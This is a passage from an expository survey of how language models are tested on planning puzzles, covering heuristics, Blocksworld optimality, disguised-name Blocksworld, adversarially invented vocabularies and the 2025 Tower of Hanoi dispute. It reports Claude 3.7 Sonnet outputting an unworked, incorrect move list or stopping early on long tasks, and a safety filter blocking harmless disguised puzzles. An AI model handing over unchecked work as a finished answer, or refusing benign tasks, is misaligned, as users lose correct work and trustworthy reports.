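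The best estimate was $h_{add}$, a heuristic from classical planning that needs no training. On the three domains reserved for testing, its mean rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan was 0.931, where 1 means that both put the problems in the same order. Counting the goals gave 0.802 and counting the objects gave 0.657. A neural network that the researchers designed for the purpose scored only 0.400.

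Like Hoffmann's heuristic, $h_{add}$ ignores everything that actions destroy. It starts with the facts that are true now, at level 0. Level 1 adds every fact that some currently possible action would make true, level 2 adds what becomes possible after that, and so on. In Debnath and colleagues' version, the estimate is the sum of the levels at which the missing goals first appear:

$$h_{add}(s) = \sum_{g \text{ not yet true in } s} \text{level}(g).$$

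(The usual definition also adds up the costs of an action's preconditions.)

The Sussman problem from Blocksworld shows the calculation. C is on A, B is beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. B can be moved onto C immediately, so that goal appears at level 1. C has to come off A before A can go on B, so that goal appears at level 2. The two levels add up to an estimate of 3, which is also the length of the shortest plan.

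Suppose the player makes the greedy move and puts B on C. One goal is now true. The other appears at level 3, after B and C have moved out of the way, so the estimate is still 3. The true distance is 4, because moving B off C undoes a goal the player then has to achieve again. The estimate is too low because, in the heuristic's simplified problem, B remains on C even after it has moved.

Here the omission changes the estimate by only one move, but in an irreversible puzzle it can make a dead end look solvable. When the Spanner worker has reached the gate with one spanner and three nuts are loose, $h_{add}$ is 3, the same as it would be with three spanners, because each nut can be tight at level 1. A tester who relied on this number would rate a solvable position and an unsolvable one as equally difficult.

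The high correlation does not test this weakness, because all three domains let the player undo moves. They were Blocksworld (0.894), the same puzzle with meaningless names (0.923) and Logistics, a delivery problem (0.976). In Logistics, $h_{add}$ did no better than counting undelivered packages, because every package could first arrive at the same level. No plan was longer than 12 moves, so the result may not carry over to long problems.

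Even a perfect estimate of plan length would not show how much searching a problem requires. On a sample of 60 Blocksworld problems, Debnath and colleagues found that the number of blocks had a correlation of 0.916 with the number of states a separate solver examined. Across the full test set, the number of blocks had a correlation of only 0.764 with plan length.

### Finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld

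Asking for the shortest plan can make choices harder even in a reversible puzzle. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Google's reasoning model Gemini 3 Pro four sets of Blocksworld problems with one solved example. A program checked whether each plan worked, and the researchers compared the plan's length with the shortest possible length.

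In this version, moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. The goal blocks initially sit in separate towers under other blocks, and the player has to dig them out and stack them. If $T$ is the set of goal blocks and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of $b$, the shortest plan has

$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,\text{depth}(b) + 2(|T|-1)$$

actions. For example, the easiest problem in one set has 50 blocks and asks for block 3 on top of block 16. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so clearing them takes 20 actions and the final move takes two, for a total of 22.

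The problems grow in different ways across the four sets. The results below come from the detailed counts in the paper's appendix. LAMA, a conventional planner that only has to find a valid plan, had 60 seconds per problem.

| Problem set | What grows | Problems | Gemini: valid plans | Gemini: shortest plans | LAMA: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Tower height, with one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
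| Harvest | Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Grand Challenge | Height, towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

(The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, which does not match these counts of 33% and 36%.)

Gemini's longest correct plan in High Towers had 619 actions, and no shorter plan would have worked. The length is remarkable, but the problem involves little choice. The model has to find the right tower and remove everything above the goal block. At least ten of Gemini's 35 failed plans in this set had the right number of actions, which suggests that it often had the right approach but made an error somewhere in the sequence.

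Interleaved Harvest requires more thought about order, because the player has to alternate between towers and can save actions by putting some goal blocks straight onto the new tower instead of leaving them on the table first. Gemini produced valid plans about as often as in the ordinary Harvest set, but only 5 of 18 were as short as possible, compared with 9 of 14 in the ordinary set. Most of the other interleaved plans were about 20 to 35% too long. Bohnet and colleagues think the model fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. The samples are small, but the results are what one would expect if the model had a reliable procedure and did not always look for a better one.

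The researchers also rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini found valid plans for 14 High Towers, 13 Harvest and 14 Grand Challenge problems in this form, so it did not depend entirely on familiar wording. In successful attempts, it used about 47 tokens of working per action in the shortest plan, and this rate stayed steady across problem sizes. That looks more like following a procedure step by step than searching through a growing number of alternatives.

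Gemini produced more valid plans than the planner LAMA in every set, but LAMA had a 60-second limit, so the result is a weak comparison of their planning ability. A short program written for these problems could also follow the digging procedure directly.

### A proposal for matched levels

To measure the effect of a fatal move, a tester needs two levels that differ in little besides that move. Zhang and colleagues come fairly close with a maze game that keeps Sokoban's pictures and question formats but removes the boxes, so every move is reversible. With text boards and an updated view after at most three moves, GPT-6.1 solved 96.4% of the mazes and 85.3% of the Sokoban levels, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 100% and 84.0%. Across text and image boards, 131 of the 140 interactive Sokoban games that the two models lost ended in a dead end. Fatal pushes clearly matter here, but the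 mazes are also easier because the models don't have to track boxes or walk round them.

The following design is a proposal and has no experimental results behind it. It changes a single square of the small board from the first section:

```
trap        safe
######      ######
#.   #      #.   #
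## $@#      ## $@#
###  #      ##   #
######      ######
```

Both boards have a shortest plan of seven moves, and dlUruLL solves either one. The player has the same three legal first moves on each board, and pushing left brings the box equally close to the goal. On the left board, that push traps the box in a corner. The right board has an extra floor square that lets the player get below the box and push it up, so LdlUruL also solves that board in seven moves.

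This pair is too easy for a real test, because a rule about corners gives the answer. A tester could build harder pairs as follows:

1. Generate solvable levels by pulling boxes backward from a solved board, and use a solver to find the shortest plans.
2. Look for a position along a shortest plan where a push brings a box closer to a goal but the solver proves it fatal. Discard the level if simple rules about corners and walls are enough to avoid the push.
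3. Add or remove wall squares until the same push is safe, while the shortest plan and the number of legal moves at that position stay the same.
4. Sort the pairs by the delay before the fatal push shows, so that some require looking further ahead than others.
5. Give the model the two levels separately, in random order, and accept any plan that reaches the goal.

The tester could vary length independently by adding the same stretch of corridor before the decision in both levels, then running the solver again to check that nothing else has changed.

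Suppose a model solves 80% of the safe levels and 60% of the traps. If slips are equally common in both, it avoids the fatal move about $0.60/0.80 = 75\%$ of the time. A gap that widens with the delay would suggest limited lookahead, whereas slips would be the likelier cause if solve rates fell equally on both boards as the corridor grew. The safe board has an advantage, however, because it has two shortest plans and the trap has only one. The tester should therefore also run a random player and a greedy player on every pair to see how much of the gap appears without any lookahead.

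## Hiding the names in a planning problem

*Obfuscation* replaces the names in a planning problem with meaningless or misleading ones. The moves, dead ends and shortest plans stay the same, so it allows a cleaner comparison than moving a wall, which can change a puzzle in ways the tester doesn't intend. If a model then fails on problems it could solve before, either the old names were helping it or the new ones hindered it.

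### One problem in three vocabularies

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, use a version of Blocksworld in which lifting a block and putting it down are separate actions. In PDDL, lifting a block from the table can be written like this:

```
(:action pick-up
 :parameters (?block)
 :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?block) (clear ?block))
 :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?block))
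              (not (clear ?block)) (holding ?block)))
```

The symbol `?block` stands for any block. The player can pick it up if nothing is on top of it, it is on the table and the hand is empty. The hand then holds the block, and `not` marks the three facts that stop being true. Here is the same action with misleading names:

```
(:action attack
 :parameters (?block)
 :precondition (and (harmony) (planet ?block) (province ?block))
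 :effect (and (not (harmony)) (not (planet ?block))
              (not (province ?block)) (pain ?block)))
```

Another disguise uses random strings of 16 characters. Suppose block B is on C, with A and D beside them, and the goal is to have C on B. The shortest plan has four actions in every version:

| Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| unstack B from C | feast B from C | wio5amhq7814n006 object_1 object_2 |
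| put down B | succumb B | kip9uw781pv62umn object_1 |
| pick up C | attack C | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_2 |
| stack C on B | overcome C from B | j4gv801gnu2it0yj object_2 object_1 |

It is easy to prove that renaming never changes which plans work. Treat a state $s$ as the set of facts that are true in it. An action $a$ is possible when its preconditions $pre(a)$ are all in $s$, and it produces the state $(s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$. Let $f$ be a renaming that gives every name a different new name. Then

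$$pre(a) \subseteq s \iff f(pre(a)) \subseteq f(s),$$

$$f\big((s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)\big) = \big(f(s) \setminus f(del(a))\big) \cup f(add(a)).$$

A renamed action is possible in exactly the same situations as the original, and it leads to the renamed version of the same state. This holds for every move, so a plan solves the original problem exactly when its renamed version solves the disguised one. Every goal distance stays the same, so a fatal move is still fatal. The new names must differ from each other. If "clear" and "on the table" both became "planet", stacking something on a block would also delete the fact that the block was on the table.

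Conventional solvers manipulate the symbols without using their meanings. One of them, Fast Downward, solved all 600 of Valmeekam and colleagues' problems in each of the three versions, in 0.265 seconds on average.

### What a disguise rules out

Ordinary training text often contains "pick up" followed by "put down", so a model can produce a plausible sequence of block moves from such patterns alone. Hiding the names removes these cues and stops the model from copying a remembered solution word for word. A model that still solves the problem has probably worked from the rules in the prompt.

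However, hiding the names doesn't hide the structure. The four Blocksworld actions form two pairs, and the actions in each pair undo each other. Someone who has seen many planning problems may notice this whatever the names are. A model that recognizes Blocksworld can translate the problem back and use any method it remembers, such as putting every block on the table first.

A stronger control is to invent the rules as well as the names. *Reasoning Core* (2025) does this by generating a random planning domain for each problem. A puzzle with unfamiliar rules can still be easy. The paper's printed example has one action and two goals, and is solved by applying the action to each of the two objects, in either order.

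A failure on a disguised problem is also hard to interpret. The model has to keep track of what each strange name means while it plans, so it may fail by mixing up the names even if its planning is sound. Obfuscation doesn't make the problem require more lookahead, since disguised Blocksworld has no more dead ends than ordinary Blocksworld.

### Mystery Blocksworld and the early failures

Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains at the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing solvers did not rely on domain-specific knowledge. One of them was Mystery, the puzzle with fuel-burning vehicles in Hoffmann's classification. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) borrowed the name and the disguise but applied them to Blocksworld, because the same researchers had already tested models on it. The resulting Mystery Blocksworld therefore lacks the dead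 ends that make the original Mystery difficult for solvers.

Mystery Blocksworld became widely known through *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022). It has about 26,250 prompts, covering Blocksworld, the delivery problem Logistics and disguised versions of both. Some prompts require a model to write a plan, and others to check one, predict its result or repair it after an unexpected change. Most published results use its 600 Blocksworld problems, which have only three to five blocks.

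Early models failed almost completely once the names changed. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the 600 problems in English without a solved example. It solved 210 with ordinary names, one with misleading names and none with random strings. The English versions also differed in format, but GPT-4 still did far worse with misleading names when both versions were in PDDL, solving three problems compared with 106 with ordinary names. The researchers concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, because changing the names should not affect reasoning.

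That conclusion seems right for GPT-4, but the standard is demanding. In the same study, 39 of 50 people solved an ordinary Blocksworld problem. The researchers did not give people the disguised version, which many would presumably have found harder too.

The 2024 study by Valmeekam and colleagues added a dictionary of the disguised names to the prompt, explaining for example that "Province object a" means that nothing is on top of block A. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the Mystery problems, which suggests that decoding the names was not the only obstacle. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tested a model with extra training on planning problems. The model solved none of the disguised problems and tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions. It may have recognized the puzzle, but it could not use the new vocabulary.

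OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, made the first large gains in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. No conventional language model in the same comparison reached 5% on the misleading version. The random-string prompt also had a new format, so the names may not explain all of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a fall from 94% to 52% in Logistics. Longer plans lowered o1-preview's score more than either disguise did. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems with ordinary names.

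Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals, such as having C on D and D on C. Recognizing a dead end likewise requires recognizing that no plan exists. The model identified 27% of the problems as impossible when they used ordinary names and 16% when they used random strings. With random strings, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

Misleading words can cause failures unrelated to planning. In the 2024 comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no answers to the Mystery problems because a safety filter classed the exchange as potentially dangerous, presumably in response to words like "attack" and "pain". Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got answers from the same model with solved examples in the prompt. It solved 22.3% of their Mystery problems, or 37.8%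 when it repeatedly criticized and revised its own plans. All these models are now several generations old.

### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's main set. New tasks reduce the risk that a model has seen the answer in training, although the domains are public.

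Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. The program VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. Three conventional solvers had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In the disguised version, the researchers replaced the name of every action, object and predicate (a property or relation such as "clear") with a random string.

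| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (solver) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| DecStar (solver) | 227 | 227 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| LAMA (solver) | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more ordinary tasks than the best solver, and only three fewer when random strings replaced the names. This rules out the claim that language models can plan only by exploiting familiar words. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 depended much more on the names but still solved many disguised tasks, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved none.

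The disguise still made the tasks harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It wrote far more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of the tasks it no longer solved. The solvers also needed much less computation, typically finishing in seconds on a single processor core.

### Recognizing a puzzle through its disguise

Corrêa and colleagues were able to inspect Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often worked out which puzzle it was solving. For example, it identified a disguised task as Sokoban because the task involved pushing things around a grid. It consistently recognized four of the eight domains and never recognized the other four. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45, with the best of the three solvers for comparison.

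| Domain | Task | Dead ends | Best solver | Gemini, ordinary names | Gemini, random strings | Recognized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | None | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern | Possible | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to goals | Possible | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport | Deliver packages | None | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches | Possible | 31 | 44 | 40 | No |
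| Miconic | Run an elevator | None | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers | Collect and transmit data | Possible | 34 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner | Collect spanners, tighten nuts | Possible | 38 | 45 | 44 | No |

The unrecognized domains are the better test of planning from the rules alone. With the names hidden, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had relied on identifying the puzzle and recalling how to solve it, its results should have fallen sharply in the unrecognized domains.

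This evidence is good but limited, because a model may draw on a familiar method without naming the puzzle in its reasoning. Three of the four unrecognized domains also have fairly simple procedures, which a model could work out from the rules without much search. The exception is Rovers, where Gemini solved few tasks even with ordinary names. Small differences within a domain mean little, since Gemini solved four more Transport tasks after the names changed.

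The other models show a different pattern, with proportionally larger losses on the four domains that Gemini recognized. GPT-5 fell from 73 to 43 on those domains (41%), but only from 132 to 109 on the others (17%). DeepSeek-R1's losses were 76% and 24%. Familiar names may have helped these models most in the best-known puzzles, or those puzzles may be harder to follow when random strings replace the names. Corrêa and colleagues inspected only Gemini's reasoning for signs of recognition, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

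### Spanner and Sokoban compared

Spanner and Sokoban both have dead ends, because the worker in Spanner can't walk back and the player in Sokoban can't pull a box. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks and only 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks. LAMA did better on Sokoban, solving 21 tasks there and 15 in Spanner.

Comparing the models with LAMA on Spanner makes them look better than they are. LAMA is partly guided by a heuristic like Hoffmann's, which overlooks many of Spanner's dead ends. DecStar, another conventional solver, solved most of the same tasks (38).

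The results show that dead ends alone do not stop these models from solving tasks. A worker who walks to the gate without a spanner has lost, so every Spanner task with a loose nut contains at least one dead end. Gemini also solved 44 of 45 Childsnack tasks, where using gluten-free ingredients for the wrong children can leave none for those who need them. It solved between 30 and 36 tasks in each of Blocksworld, Miconic and Transport, which have no dead ends.

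It is less certain why the models avoid the dead ends in Spanner. They may pick up every spanner before walking on, which always works. That rule doesn't depend on the names, which would explain why Gemini still solved 44 tasks when random strings replaced the names, even though it didn't recognize the domain. GPT-5 solved 38 in that version. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Spanner, but they do not report whether the models state or follow this rule.

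Sokoban has no comparably simple rule that works for every level, since rules about corners and walls miss some fatal pushes. The low Sokoban scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the tasks differ in other ways. For example, some have as many as 78 boxes to track. Corrêa and colleagues count only valid plans, so a model could fail a task by making a fatal push, making an illegal move or ending its plan too soon.

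Plan length is another possible cause. LAMA's longest plan had 21 steps in Spanner and 860 in Sokoban. However, LAMA failed on 30 Spanner tasks, and Spanner tasks had up to 474 spanners, so its 21-step maximum is weak evidence of how long the models' plans were.

A small change to Spanner would test the explanation more directly. Suppose the worker reaches the gate with two spanners, one that fits both nuts and one that fits only the left nut. Using the first spanner on the left nut makes immediate progress but leaves nothing that fits the right nut. Picking up every spanner no longer guarantees success, because the worker also has to consider which spanner the remaining nut will need. If models that solve ordinary Spanner failed here at similar plan lengths, that would suggest they had been relying on the simple rule. This variant is a proposal, and there are no results for it yet.

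### Replacing the names gradually

In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues reported an experiment with Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and 40 small Blocksworld problems that breadth-first search had already solved. At each stage, they replaced more of the action and predicate names with labels such as `act1` and `pred3`. They used the same 40 problems at every stage, so differences between problems could not affect the comparison.

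| Names replaced | Problems solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The overall fall from 67.5% to 40% is probably real, but the sample is too small to show the exact pattern of the decline. The model attempted every problem. Debnath and colleagues attribute the decline to more plans containing malformed actions or actions whose preconditions were not met.

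A separate comparison in the same paper gave mixed results. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of 40 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of 40 disguised ones, while a smaller Qwen model fell from 40% to zero. The researchers could not explain the difference. The ordinary and disguised problems came from independently generated sets, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the gradual experiment, but it still means that the size of the drop could depend a good deal on the choice of problems.

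In the gradual experiment, Qwen lost 41% of the problems it had originally solved, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% in Corrêa and colleagues' test. Part of this gap arises because Qwen's figure covers one domain, while Gemini's is an average of eight. On Blocksworld alone, Gemini lost 9%, GPT-5 lost 43% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 84%. Qwen's result is therefore not unusual, though its problems were far smaller. Gemini is the exception, and Blocksworld is one of the domains it recognized.

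The models also had very different amounts of space for reasoning. Qwen could write at most 2,048 tokens. It was instructed to think step by step but output only the plan, and the checker required every line to be a valid action, so any written reasoning would apparently have counted as an error. Gemini could spend tens of thousands of tokens working out what the names meant and checking each move. GPT-4.1's fall to zero suggests that extended reasoning matters here, but neither study tested the same model with both a short and a long limit, so they can't separate the effect of more reasoning from that of a stronger model.

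### Why the choice of new names matters

The two studies also used different kinds of replacement names, and some kinds are harder for models than others. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested three kinds in 35 games, asking models to work out the state of a game several steps ahead. Models did best with the original names, and they did better with random strings than with dictionary words or numbered placeholders. The researchers suggest that words bring in irrelevant meanings, while placeholders such as "term1" and "term2" are easy to confuse. If so, labels like `pred1` and `pred2` may have made Qwen's task harder than random strings would have. However, the game experiment didn't require models to produce plans, and o1-preview did worse with random strings than with misleading words.

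Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the most damaging names they could find. They trained a small language model to invent vocabularies, rewarding it mainly when a reasoning model failed to solve the renamed problem. A solver confirmed that each problem still had a solution. On Blocksworld, two reasoning models produced valid plans at these rates:

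| Names | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 92% |
| Random English words | 56% | 44% |
| Invented to mislead, without training | 55% | 72% |
| Invented after training | 33% | 40% |

The last row shows how far results can fall under deliberate attack, so it is a poor guide to performance with typical unfamiliar names. In the middle rows, o4-mini surprisingly did much better with names that a model had invented to mislead it than with random words. A result from a single set of replacement names may therefore depend as much on the words chosen as on the model's planning.

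Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each name from the task description. In a simple task about walking to an object, it recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies with which it had usually failed. It also planned successfully when the researchers rewrote the task using its translations. The Blocksworld results were broadly similar, though it recovered somewhat fewer meanings. So the model could often decode the names and often plan, but had trouble doing both at once. GPT-4's failure in 2024 was different, because even a complete dictionary barely helped it.

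## Answer format and the 2025 dispute over Tower of Hanoi

Unfamiliar names can overload a model that can otherwise plan, and so can having to write out a very long plan. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether the length of the plans explained the best-known failures of reasoning models. The dispute began in June, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They reported that reasoning models *collapse* on puzzles beyond a certain size, meaning that their success rate falls to about zero, and suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers. They later revised the paper and its appendix.

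### Apple's experiment

The researchers used Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocksworld, and made each puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, pairs of people or blocks. They collected 25 answers from each model at each size. They mainly compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without a long chain of thought. The pairs were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

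Each model had to give its whole plan in one answer, as a list of moves. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, `[1, 0, 2]` moves disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2. A program carried out the list, checked that every move was legal and compared the final position with the goal. One wrong move made the whole answer fail.

Claude and DeepSeek could generate up to 64,000 tokens, or word fragments, per answer. The chain of thought counts toward this limit, and the prompt told the models to write out every move of any solution they considered while thinking.

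### Where the models failed

Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on the largest ones.

The collapse came at very different plan lengths:

| Puzzle | Length of the shortest plan | Where the models failed |
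|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Blocksworld | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | 30 blocks |
| Checker Jumping | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves for $n$ checkers a side | Plans of very roughly ten moves |
| River Crossing | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

Plan length can't explain why models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about a hundred moves, yet consistently failed Checker Jumping and River Crossing puzzles that take about a tenth as many.

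The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The decline was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the decline as a limit on how well reasoning scales with difficulty.

They also recorded where each answer first went wrong. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, Claude's first error often came around move 100. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, it typically came around move 50. Some twelve-disk answers went wrong before move 50, sooner than many ten-disk answers. In the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, the first error came as early as move 4.

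The Tower of Hanoi results do not fit a constant error rate per move. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If that means 24 correct answers out of 25, then at the same error rate per move it would solve eight disks about 72% of the time, and half of its ten-disk answers would still be correct at move 500. The actual errors came much sooner, so the models were less reliable per move on large puzzles, even near the start of the move list. Either larger puzzles make slips more common, or the models approach them differently.

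### Did the models run out of space?

Opus and Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the experiment's design had produced most of the failures. "C. Opus" is Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model that wrote part of the text. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Alex Lawsen later called the comment a joke full of errors and was surprised that so many people had taken it seriously. Some of its objections are still sound, and other people have raised them independently.

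The comment's first version greatly overestimated how many tokens an answer needs. It assumed that a model had to repeat the full list of moves at every step, when the answer contains the list only once. Under that assumption, $n$ disks would need about $5(2^n-1)^2$ tokens. Opus and Lawsen concluded that 64,000 tokens were enough for only seven or eight disks, almost exactly where the models' accuracy collapsed. Their formula actually gives a limit of six, since seven disks would need about 80,600 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, which would have been impossible if the formula were right.

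The corrected version assumes about ten tokens per move:

$$T(n) \approx 10\,(2^n - 1).$$

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

According to the corrected comment, the full list of moves fits within the token limit for puzzles of up to 12 or 13 disks. Strictly, it fits only up to 12, or up to 11 if the model writes the list once in its chain of thought and again in its answer. Failures on larger puzzles are therefore not evidence about reasoning. But the limit doesn't explain why the models failed at 8 or 9 disks, or an error at move 100, which comes only about 1,000 tokens into the list.

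A model might also stop long before it runs out of space. Opus and Lawsen cite an answer, posted on Twitter by someone repeating the experiment, that ended with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early doesn't introduce a wrong move, so it can't account for the errors that Apple's checker found partway through the lists.

In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, reports repeating the Tower of Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With nine or more disks, the model wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced an incorrect list of moves without working through them. This would explain both the early errors and the drop in reasoning. Chan sees the drop as good judgment, since the model recognized a long and error-prone task and looked for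 an alternative.

In their revised appendix, however, Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the failures are not simply due to a lack of space or computation. The models reduced their reasoning while still well below the token limit. At eight disks and above, the ordinary models sometimes got further before their first error than the reasoning models did.

That seems right about the hard limit, but it doesn't rule out Chan's explanation. A reasoning model that skips its working loses its main advantage, so it could easily do no better than an ordinary model. The revised paper also describes a filter that keeps only answers in the requested format, which would remove a plain refusal but not the kind of careless list that Chan saw.

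Chan gives no counts for this behavior and describes it mainly for Claude, so it may not explain the other models' failures. This explanation also fits Checker Jumping less well, because nine checkers a side need only 99 moves. In later experiments, including those in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models were asked for the moves in stages, which tests more directly how much the answer's length matters.

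### Giving the models the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models a method for solving Tower of Hanoi. The method moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the goal peg, then the smaller tower on top of it. It moves each smaller tower by the same three steps, down to a single disk. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers found this surprising because carrying out a method should take much less computation than discovering one.

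The result is less surprising if the models already knew the method, as Claude evidently did when Chan tested it, because supplying it again would add nothing. The experiment does suggest that discovering the method was not the obstacle. The remaining possible causes are errors in carrying out the method, the length of the task, and the models declining to complete it.

The researchers tried the same thing with Checker Jumping, again without much improvement. But there they supplied only a general search method, which tries every legal move, continues from each new position, and goes back when it reaches a dead end. A model that follows it still has to examine many lines of play in its chain of thought. The short recipe of alternating runs, which gives the color of every move, would have been a fairer counterpart to the Tower of Hanoi algorithm.

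Opus and Lawsen changed the form of the answer instead. They asked four models for a program in the language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, and report "very high accuracy" with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The comment gives no exact success rates, and a footnote admits that there were too few trials for a strong statistical test. The result is still easy to believe, because the program is very short. In Python, it can look like this:

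```
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(n, start, goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

A program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks differs from one for three only in the disk count. Writing such a program is also a standard exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued that systems that can't manage eight disks will not "solve physics", though he conceded that many people fail at that size too. Chan replied that he would probably make mistakes in a list of 1,023 moves himself and would write a program instead. He also asked why anyone should judge a model without tools when ordinary chatbots can run code.

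Chan is clearly right if the goal is to solve the puzzle, but a test of lookahead has a narrower purpose. If a model wrote a breadth-first search program for Sokoban, the program would do the lookahead. The model would have shown that it knew a suitable method, which is useful, but not that it could foresee the result of a push.

### River Crossing with six pairs

In Apple's River Crossing test, Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more, which made the puzzles with six or more pairs impossible. Chan pointed this out, as did Opus and Lawsen. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) gives the smallest boat that works: two seats for two or three pairs, three seats for four or five pairs, and four seats for any larger number.

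The puzzle Efimova writes about has the same rules as Apple's, with jealous husbands in place of the agents and their wives in place of the actors.

Six pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats. Once there are agents on both banks, the safety rule requires every actor to be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The first agents to reach the far bank arrive in a boat that holds three people, so at most three pairs can be there at that point.

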